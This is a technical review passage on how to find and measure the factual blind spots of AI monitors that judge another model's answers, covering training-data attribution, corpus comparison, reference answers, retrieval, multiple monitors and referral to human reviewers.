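Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) built TrackStar, a method that could search an entire training corpus, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. TrackStar divides each number in a gradient by that number's typical size, which the training software has already recorded. It then compresses billions of numbers into 65,536 by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. Next, it reduces the weight of directions shared by many documents or by all questions with the same wording, and scales every gradient to the same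 length. The compressed gradients can be stored, so a new question needs only one new gradient. For the 365 million passages in C4, the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

*TRAK* (2023) described fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to generate a given fact. Earlier tests had made this task look easier than it is. Chang and colleagues used TRAK for comparison, and their version scored 0.401 when each fact came with only 300 unrelated sentences to rule out, where 1 means that a sentence stating the fact always comes first. With all 19.6 million sentences in the collection, it scored 0.001.

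### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence it

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on C4. They compared it with BM25, an ordinary keyword search that favours documents containing the rarer words in a query. For each method, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

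| Method | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the answer more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar chose. The extra training step may give TrackStar an advantage, because it changes the model along the same kind of gradient that TrackStar uses to rank passages. The step also measures the effect of training a finished model on a passage once more, which can differ from the passage's effect during the original training.

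Many of the influential passages support a guess at the fact. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have inferred the city from an Ethiopian first name. A monitor could make the same guess without having read anything about Shumye, so a fact like this isn't necessarily a blind spot. Passages that matched only part of a name were more common for rarer facts. As models got larger and trained for longer, TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often.

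More recent benchmarks try to stop keyword search from winning through shared words. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that a model trained on them learned a false fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 found 31.3% of the supporting documents in its top 50, and comparing gradients found 62.6%. Simply comparing the model's hidden states found 62.5%, so gradients added almost nothing at this size. Gradients had a clearer lead in a 1-billion-parameter model, where the best gradient method found 50.0% and hidden states found 37.6%. Two methods that approximate curvature, including a relative of K-FAC, couldn't be scaled to the 8-billion-parameter model.

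The best results so far come from training a separate model to match answers with sources. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and variants of them, then asked questions about the contents, some of them disguised with, for example, role-play or irrelevant text. On average, the trained matcher put a correct source in the top ten for 52.2% of answers, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven search methods. The matcher learned from answers whose sources were known, and it only had to search a few thousand articles and their variants. Developers rarely have either advantage with a full training corpus.

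### Searching for the answer's own words

OLMoTrace takes the corroborative approach, searching all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data for stretches of the model's answer that appear there word for word (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by keyword. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in OLMo's training documents, and a user could open one to check the claim.

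The OLMoTrace paper warns that a match shouldn't be read as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The matching words may come from a fictional story, or the model may have learned the fact from a different wording. Changing a few words can also hide the source. In a test on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a competing tool did when the names in longer snippets had been changed.

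### Removing documents and training again

Only retraining can show directly whether a set of documents taught a model a fact. Kandpal and colleagues retrained on a whole corpus. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used less compute by repeating only part of the training of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They found facts that a model had learned between two saved versions, changed the documents it had read in between, and repeated that stretch of training.

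Replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of these facts lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a rule that always gave the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half stopped the models from learning the facts, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Moving documents with both halves earlier in training made the models learn more of the facts early, though never all of them. Some knowledge may have come from documents the models had read before the repeated stretch, or from chains of facts spread over several documents.

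Although TrackStar's passages had more effect on a finished model, keyword search can also find documents that matter during training. Replacing the documents that BM25, a keyword search method, ranked highest cut the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SciQ science questions from 80.6% to 50.6%. Replacing those chosen by a neural search method cut it to 55.0%.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with and without the sentences behind particular facts. They deleted sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and those that mentioned only one half if that half was fairly rare. The model trained on all of Wikipedia knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts with at least ten joint mentions. The model trained without the deleted sentences still knew about 400 of those, but not the other 261. It chose from lists of possible answers, so it could sometimes guess correctly,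 and the deletions also made it less likely to choose some of the wrong options. The search for sentences to delete may also have missed some that used other names.

They then tested whether influence functions could find the deleted sentences for the facts the model had lost. On average, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, or 35% for a model trained on a different corpus. This comparison also used wrong answers to sharpen the scores. Influence functions did better than keyword search here, but most of the sentences they returned still didn't state the fact.

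Deletion can miss rare facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaced names throughout a training corpus with placeholders but missed 10% to 13% of mentions, and it reports that these were more likely to be rare names. Deleting text can also harm a model in general. To separate this harm from the effect of losing specific facts, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) compares a model trained without certain facts with one trained without randomly chosen sentences that don't mention the people or things involved.

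Researchers can instead insert documents into the training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that after OLMo 2 was trained once on a new document, the document's log-probability per token rose by 0.0221 more than that of a similar document the model hadn't been trained on. This difference makes each token about 2% more likely. The inserted document showed the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. Training on a document once therefore has a measurable effect, but an effect this small doesn't mean that the model could recall a date from the document.

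### Comparing the target's corpus with the monitor's

To look for blind spots, a developer could apply these tools to both models' training data.

1. Ask the target each question several times and keep the facts it knows.
2. Search the target's corpus for documents that state each fact. For the museum, this means searching for its full name with "1931", then using keyword search to find other wordings, and reading the best matches.
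3. Search the monitor's corpus in the same way, including aliases and any other languages the monitor has learned.
4. Flag a fact if documents in the target's corpus state it and few or none in the monitor's do, allowing for the size of each corpus.
5. Show the monitor right and wrong answers for some flagged and some unflagged facts, to check that it makes more mistakes on the flagged ones.

The models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained are a useful example because both corpora are open. One model learned from English Wikipedia and the other from a sample of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The training sets were similar in size, at 4.8 and 5.6 billion tokens. Here a fact counts as supported if its two halves appear together at least ten times. The counts of known facts are approximate because they come from the published percentages.

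| | Wikipedia model | Common Corpus model |
|---|---|---|
| Supported facts, out of 7,731 | 3,221 | 601 |
| Supported facts the model knew | 660 | 113 |
| Unsupported facts the model knew | 376 | 165 |

Suppose the Wikipedia model is the target and the Common Corpus model is its monitor. The developer would flag at least 2,620 facts as supported only in Wikipedia, even if Wikipedia also supported all 601 facts supported in Common Corpus. The target knew at most 660 of the flagged facts, so about a quarter at most could be blind spots. The procedure starts by asking the target because it, too, would mostly be guessing on the rest.

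The search results give some indication of what the monitor knows. It knew 19% of the facts supported in its corpus and 2% of the others. Yet more than half of the facts it knew were unsupported. It may have learned some of these from fewer than ten mentions and guessed others from related text. A flag therefore suggests that the monitor lacks a fact, but only testing the monitor can confirm it.

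### Why tracing the target's answer is not enough

Attribution on the target alone can't show whether the monitor has learned a fact, because the scores depend on the target's parameters and training documents. If the scores for a date point to a local history, the monitor may have trained on the same book without retaining the date, or learned it from a newspaper that wasn't in the target's training data. A smaller monitor could lack the fact even if it trained on the same corpus as the target.

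A developer can run attribution on the monitor as well, but a high influence score in the monitor's corpus doesn't show that the monitor knows the fact. The method always returns ten top-ranked passages, even for an answer the model doesn't know. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers from their model. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top passages supported the answer, often because the question had more than one right answer. Most of the passages only matched part of a name.

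A missing document is also weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact when the fact can be worked out. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA. The models reproduced some results from test sets newer than their knowledge cutoffs. The training data had made these answers plausible without containing them. A model wouldn't work out an arbitrary fact this way, such as the button museum's opening date.

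### When the monitor cannot have seen the fact

Sometimes a developer knows the monitor's count is zero without searching its corpus. The target may have a later knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), or its developer may have licensed a private archive or fine-tuned it on a company's internal documents. A developer who used internal documents can write test questions directly from them. The invented articles in *DataDignity* are a controlled version of this situation. The count is less certain for licensed text, because other sites may repeat facts from a newspaper archive that the monitor wasn't trained on.

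Stated cutoff dates are imprecise. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on dated facts fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before the cutoff its developer gives. The model still claimed to know about events as late as early 2023. One possible reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for years, so recent events appear in fewer documents. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs in some models, perhaps from different stages of training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past the stated date. A developer who compares only the official dates could miss more than two years of blind spots.

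The date of a claim can also be misleading. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checks published after models' cutoffs and found that some were about older events or policies, which the models could have learned about in training.

Researchers have measured how well models check claims from before and after their training cutoffs, with conflicting results. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports a sharp fall in performance on later claims. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o judged 80.45% of later claims correctly, compared with 72.57% of earlier ones, and the gain for GPT-3.5 was even larger. A model can score well on later claims without knowing about recent events, because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that look false and the model can simply reject whatever it doesn't recognise. To measure a blind spot, a study would have to report separately how often the judge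 rejects true recent facts. No published study appears to do this for a judge with an older cutoff than its target.

The closest experiment uses invented people. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, gave models a stream of true and false claims to learn, with judges deciding which claims to let through. Some facts about these people were true in the made-up world, but no judge could have learned them in training. When the judges were real language models, they tended to reject these true facts if no source was given.

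They also tested whether a model's existing beliefs could replace a judge. They measured how much less likely the model rated a claim than its own answer. This measure separated lies about familiar facts from true facts about the invented people, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.83 across three small models. But it couldn't separate lies from legitimate updates to familiar facts (AUC 0.53).

An outdated monitor may do worse than chance. If the button museum moved to a new town after the monitor's cutoff, the monitor learned only the old location and may reject the new one. A search of its corpus would find many documents about the museum's location, all out of date. For facts that can change, a developer should count only documents that give the current answer. Even a correct source may not change the monitor's answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges sometimes rely on their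 own knowledge over a reference answer.

### What stands in the way

Few developers can make the full comparison. A company that monitors its model with another company's model can search only its own training corpus. It could search both corpora if it had trained both models, or if both came from fully open projects such as OLMo.

Text search is practical at this scale, but gradient-based methods need much more storage and computation. TrackStar would need about 2,500 terabytes for OLMo 2's training data if its storage grew in proportion to the number of tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU hours on much smaller models, and scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences for each question. Retraining takes even more computation, and Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated the same stretch of training on the same documents in the same order.

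The scores are also least reliable for rare facts, where they would be most useful. A rare fact may depend on one document, whose small effect is easily lost among thousands of passages with similar names. The main tests do not cover this case. Sindlinger and colleagues left out facts with fewer than ten joint mentions because they expected the models to have too little evidence to learn them.

No study appears to have used attribution to forecast a monitor's errors. Matlin and colleagues argue that a method's ability to estimate which data contributed to a behaviour and its ability to predict new outcomes each need their own evidence. A fair test would take facts the target knows, flag some by attribution and others by a plain document count, and compare how well the two sets of flags predict the monitor's wrong verdicts. Until someone runs this test, developers have little reason to use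 gradient-based attribution, because a keyword search of both corpora takes less compute and finds more of the passages that state a fact.

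## Measuring what a monitor misses and giving it the missing source

An ordinary accuracy score is a poor measure of what a monitor misses because it averages over both questions the monitor could have answered itself and questions it couldn't.

### Splitting the verdicts by what the monitor knows

A more useful test has four steps.

1. Collect questions with checked answers, including rare facts that the target knows.
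2. Ask the monitor each question several times without showing it the target's answer. Sort the questions into those it can answer and those it can't.
3. Show the monitor one answer at a time and ask whether it is right.
4. For each group, report the share of right answers it rejects (false alarms) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (missed errors).

In this invented example, a monitor judges 1,000 answers about museums, 800 of which are right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

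| Questions | Right answers | False alarms | Wrong answers | Missed errors | Correct verdicts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor can answer | 700 | 21 (3%) | 150 | 9 (6%) | 96% | 96% |
| Monitor can't answer | 100 | 30 (30%) | 50 | 33 (66%) | 58% | 52% |
| All | 800 | 51 (6%) | 200 | 42 (21%) | 91% | 86% |

The monitor's verdicts are correct 91% of the time overall, but on the questions it can't answer, its balanced accuracy is 52% with a standard error of about 4 points, so it may be doing no better than chance. These questions are 15% of the total but account for 33 of the 42 missed errors. A monitor that accepted every answer to these questions would be correct on 67% of them.

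An honest target mostly answers correctly when it knows the answer, so its own answers contain too few errors to measure how many the monitor would miss on those questions. A researcher therefore has to add wrong answers. These should be plausible, such as 1924 for the button museum, because random years are easier for the monitor to reject.

Opposite errors can also cancel out in the overall share of answers a judge marks as right. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 answers about solar cells, for which they had computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. When Opus had passages from the literature but no answer key, it marked 20.8% of the answers as right, close to the true share of 20.4%. Yet it rejected 33.2% of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of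 the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were about four times as common as right ones, each kind of mistake affected a little over 300 answers.

A developer who only wants to know how often the target is right can correct for both errors:

true share right = (share accepted − missed-error rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − missed-error rate)

Without passages or a key, Opus accepted 23.0% of the answers, with a false-alarm rate of 30.7% and a missed-error rate of 11.1%. The formula gives 11.9/58.2, or 20.4%. This has to work here because the error rates come from the same answers. In practice, a developer would estimate the rates on a test set and apply them to new answers.

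This correction is unreliable in a blind spot. For the museum questions the monitor can't answer, the denominator is 1 − 0.30 − 0.66 = 0.04, so an error of one percentage point in the share accepted becomes an error of 25 points in the result. The formula also doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

### Grading answers to questions the judge got wrong

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, split verdicts in this way for 200 questions on finance, mathematics and reasoning. Six models wrote 1,200 answers, and three human annotators marked each one. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict from the annotators. Five of the six models then served as judges, the usual name for monitors that grade answers. Because each judge had answered the same questions, the researchers knew which ones it had got right.

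The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly, no reference | Same, with human reference | Judge had answered wrongly, no reference | Same, with human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
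| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge graded less accurately on questions it had itself answered wrong, although for Yi the difference was within the margin of error. A correct reference removed most or all of this deficit, so the main cause can't be that questions that are hard to answer are also hard to grade.

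A small judge with references also did better than a large one without them. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.54 and 0.56 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.46 and 0.16 without any. This is evidence that a developer would gain more from giving a monitor a better source than from using a bigger monitor.

A reference has to be correct to help a judge. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together scored 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with references that Krumdick and colleagues had altered to be wrong. Judges can't make up for a missing reference by writing their own. When GPT-4o used its own answer to choose the better of two responses, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. References that GPT-4o wrote and humans checked worked nearly as well as human ones, at 0.61.

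Many of these questions require calculation, so a judge that failed once might still work out the answer while grading. The loss could be larger for arbitrary facts, such as when a museum opened, because the judge can't work them out, though it might recognise a date it couldn't produce. Nobody has repeated this experiment with facts sorted by training frequency.

### Which way an uninformed monitor errs

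Several studies find that judges without a reference are too generous. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges tested in three languages tended to credit wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and comparison with human ratings suggested that the changes were mostly improvements. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges recognise right answers well but are poor at spotting wrong ones, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings given without a reference cluster near the top of the scale.

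Accepting wrong answers this readily can reverse a ranking. Han and colleagues compared six question-answering systems, one of which had no access to the literature and was right only 4.2% of the time. When Qwen3-8B graded without an answer key or passages, it accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers and ranked the system first.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge to find errors in news summaries without giving it the original article, and it flagged 80% of the correct sentences. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. A judge asked whether a fluent answer is right may tend to accept it, while one told to look for errors from a list will tend to find some. Kumar and colleagues also ran this judge three times and counted an error if any run reported it, which adds false alarms.

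Showing the judge the question can make it flag more right answers. On one set of factual questions, the judge flagged 20% of right answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and flag any that differed, although the two prompts also differed in wording. A developer can't assume that a monitor that lacks the relevant facts will err on the side of caution, and should measure how often it flags right answers and how often it misses wrong ones, using the exact prompt that the monitor will use.

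### What the source adds

In their main comparison, Kumar and colleagues gave three judges 1,100 claims and asked whether a document supported each one. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it did far worse without the document than the cheapest judge did with it.

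These figures probably exaggerate what a monitor loses by not knowing a fact. A claim can be true even if a particular document doesn't support it, so a judge that knew every fact could still fail this test without the document. Factual questions with one right answer give a closer comparison. A judge that saw only the question and the answer it was judging had a balanced accuracy of 0.645. A supporting passage raised this to 0.852, and the reference answer alone raised it to 0.919.

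On news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 with the article alone to 0.618 when it also received a correct summary written by a person. The judge apparently flagged accurate sentences because their details were missing from that summary. A developer should therefore give the monitor the date itself for a question about when the button museum opened, but for an essay on the museum's history, the sources are better than a reference essay.

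The monitor may need only a small part of a source. When the judge was given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% of the errors it had found with the full text, with slightly more false alarms. Giving it a document from a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 per error-free answer with no source to 20.9, while the right document lowered them to 7.5.

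False alarms do more damage if the target acts on them, for example by changing a correct "1931" to "1924" after the monitor objects. Kumar and colleagues tested this by having a model revise its answers once on a judge's advice. On factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 77% to 73% when the judge lacked the supporting passage. But it also fell to 74% when the model was simply told to revise, so bad advice may explain little of the loss. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, accuracy fell by 7 points when the judge lacked the passage and rose by 16 points when the judge had it.

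The harm was clearest when models had to follow instructions about format and length. Advice from a judge that saw only the response lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while telling the model to revise without advice raised it to 87%. The judge's advice led the model to fix 90 requirements and break 331 it had already met. This judge lacked the whole task rather than a single fact. In a smaller test, advice from a judge that saw the request but not the detailed requirements lowered the share by 8 percentage points.

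The study's three authors all work for Hosho, a vendor. They wrote down numerical predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met their bar. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they were made. Most of the quantitative predictions derived from their theory of regulation failed, so the measured effects deserve more confidence than the theory.

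### Retrieval and facts that are rare on the web

A monitor with a search tool can look up facts it hasn't learned. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, turned answers to PopQA questions, many of them about obscure subjects, into short claims and had models judge whether the claims were true. In one version, the judge also received five snippets from a Google search. For the small model Phi-4-mini, the PR-AUC was 78.0 with retrieval and 63.0 without. PR-AUC summarises what share of the actual positives a method finds and what share of its positive verdicts are correct. Guessing scores 50 on this measure only when the two classes are equally common, so these figures aren't comparable with the AUCs for probes.

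Retrieval should help with many blind spots because a model may need to read a fact many times in training before it can recall it, but a search has to find only one page that states it. PopQA's facts come from a public database, so there is usually a source to find.

A fact that appears in few training documents is often rare on the web too, because much of the training text comes from there. Suppose a search has a 30% chance of returning any particular page that states the museum's opening date. If the chances are independent, the search will find the date 97% of the time when ten pages state it, but only 30% of the time when one page does.

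When the search doesn't find the right pages, it usually still returns others, perhaps about another museum in Tarnholt. The test with documents from the wrong question suggests that such pages will cause extra false alarms. A search can also return ten copies of the same mistaken page, which look like ten confirmations. If the target learned the fact from a private archive or internal documents, the monitor needs access to that source, since no web search will find it.

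Passages on the right topic may not be enough to check an answer either. When Han and colleagues gave Opus up to eight retrieved passages, its kappa rose only from 0.557 to 0.576. Many of their questions asked for a median or a trend across hundreds of articles, which can't be worked out from eight passages. But retrieval also helped little on questions about a single paper, where Opus accepted 30.0% of wrong answers with passages and 35.0% without. A paper often reports the efficiency of several cells, and a passage may not make clear which was best. Retrieval helped the two smaller judges more. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted 25.6% of wrong answers instead of 58.0%, but its false alarms rose from 22.4% to 44.5%.

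A monitor given the right page may still not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* found that judges sometimes trust their own knowledge over a reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that this helped when some judges overruled a wrong reference and graded the answer correctly, but it would hurt if the monitor's knowledge were out of date.

### Getting evidence from the target

The target could supply the source. If its answer gives 1931 as the museum's opening year and cites a page, the monitor can open that page and look for the date. A simple program can check that the page exists and contains the museum's name and the year. The monitor should also read the surrounding text, because a short quotation can leave out a correction in the next sentence.

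This works best when the target has looked up the fact. A model that answers from memory may give the right date but be unable to cite its source. Smith and colleagues found that models recalled references less accurately on rarer topics. A missing or false reference is therefore only weak evidence that the date is wrong.

For calculated answers, the target can show its working. The systems that Han and colleagues tested included one that answered questions by running database queries. Without an answer key, Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers. When it could read the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0%, because it detected mistakes such as calculating a mean instead of a median. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%.

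A developer with access to the target's internals can also let the monitor use the target's hidden states. Probes on these states can show whether the target recognises a subject, which a peer may be unable to tell. But probes are weakest when the target is consistently or confidently wrong, so they are better for deciding which answers to check than for approving answers.

A monitor's hidden states may contain information that its verdicts don't reflect. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets and found that those using hidden states generally did better than those using word probabilities. They also introduced a three-step method called INTRA.

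1. At each of the model's middle layers, take a weighted average of the hidden states for all the words in the claim. Training determines the weights.
2. Use a small classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that the claim is true.
3. Put the layers' estimates on a common scale and combine them with a regression.

This could help a monitor that has learned the museum's date weakly and doesn't rely on it, but not one that never learned the date.

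### Using several monitors

Peer models know different rare facts, so a second or third monitor may know what the first one doesn't. A majority vote loses much of this benefit. If one of three monitors knows the date and the other two tend to reject unfamiliar years, they will outvote it.

Judges also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the combined verdict of three language models matched another judge's wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases where that judge was confidently wrong. The combined verdict was never more accurate than the best single judge in the comparison. The judges scored written work and other responses against rubrics, so they may share fewer errors about rare dates.

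For a fact with many possible answers, a developer can ask each monitor for the date before showing it the target's answer. Suppose the target is right 70% of the time and a monitor knows 40% of the facts the target gets right. When the target is wrong, the monitor gives the same wrong year 2% of the time, which is about the rate Li found between developers. If the monitor independently says "1931", the probability that the target is right is

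(0.70 × 0.40) / (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.02) = 0.98

If the monitor gives a different answer, the probability falls only to 0.59. A match is strong evidence that the answer is right, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it is wrong, because the monitor often doesn't know the date. With several monitors, a developer should therefore look for any independent match instead of counting votes. Related models are less useful, since some of them give the same wrong answer most of the time.

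### When to refer a case to a person

The simplest rule is to refer a case whenever the monitor says it doesn't know. This depends on the monitor recognising when it doesn't know, and some evidence suggests that this is unreliable. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models a related question, whether a program could check a given rule or the rule needed judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases (kappas of 0.92 to 0.99) but much less on regulatory text (0.20 to 0.50).

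On rules for an AI agent, all four models erred in the same direction, saying that a program could check between 29% and 71% of the rules that needed judgment. A system that relied on these labels would never refer those cases for judgment. Checking for agreement with another model didn't solve the problem, because agreement rose from 30% to 77% across groups of rules while the share that a program could actually check stayed the same.

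Rhodes works for a vendor, Confidential Core AI, and a language model supplied the correct labels for the real rules. The study also concerns types of rule, not missing facts, so it applies to blind spots only by analogy. *Beyond Benchmarks* provides more direct evidence. It found that leading models were highly confident in most of their verdicts on factual claims, but disagreed no less often when they were highly confident. Confidence was informative only across the whole panel of models, which agreed much more often when every model was confident.

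A monitor's statement that it doesn't know is still a good reason to look for a source or refer the case, but it would be a mistake to skip these steps because the monitor is confident. A cautious monitor could trigger many lookups and referrals, since some models decline most questions about obscure subjects.

A frequency forecast gives the developer a rule that doesn't depend on the monitor's self-assessment. The developer sorts test questions into bands by how common their subjects are, then measures for each band how often the target is wrong and how often the monitor lacks the fact. The table combines invented figures for both measurements with the error rates from the museum example.

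| Subject | Target wrong | Monitor lacks the fact | Missed errors per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 5% | 10% | 6 | 54 |
| Less common | 30% | 50% | 108 | 116 |
| Rare | 80% | 90% | 480 | 55 |

For common subjects, the monitor can work alone. For rare ones, the developer could mark every answer as unverified until someone finds a source. This would catch all 800 errors and hold back only 200 right answers. In the middle band, the same policy would hold back 700 right answers to catch 300 errors, so searches and human reviewers are likely to be most useful there.

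These figures assume that the monitor lacks a fact equally often whether the target is right or wrong. But models tend to fail on the same questions, so there would be more missed errors and fewer false alarms than in these figures. The recall forecast from model size and frequency can be used to place the bands roughly, but test results should set the boundaries. The monitor needs a source for questions about events after its cutoff, however famous the subject is, and the risk of a wrong answer about someone's health may justify a review even in the common band.

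A reviewer also needs a source, since few people know facts like when the button museum opened. Even with a source, reviewers don't always agree. The annotators for *No Free Labels* had reference answers, and those marking the finance questions could use outside resources, but all three annotators gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers.

Before relying on a forecast of the monitor's blind spots, a developer can compare it with the monitor's own reports of what it doesn't know. Each method would refer the same number of cases from the same test questions, say 100 out of 1,000, and the better method would be the one that referred more of the cases the monitor got wrong. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.
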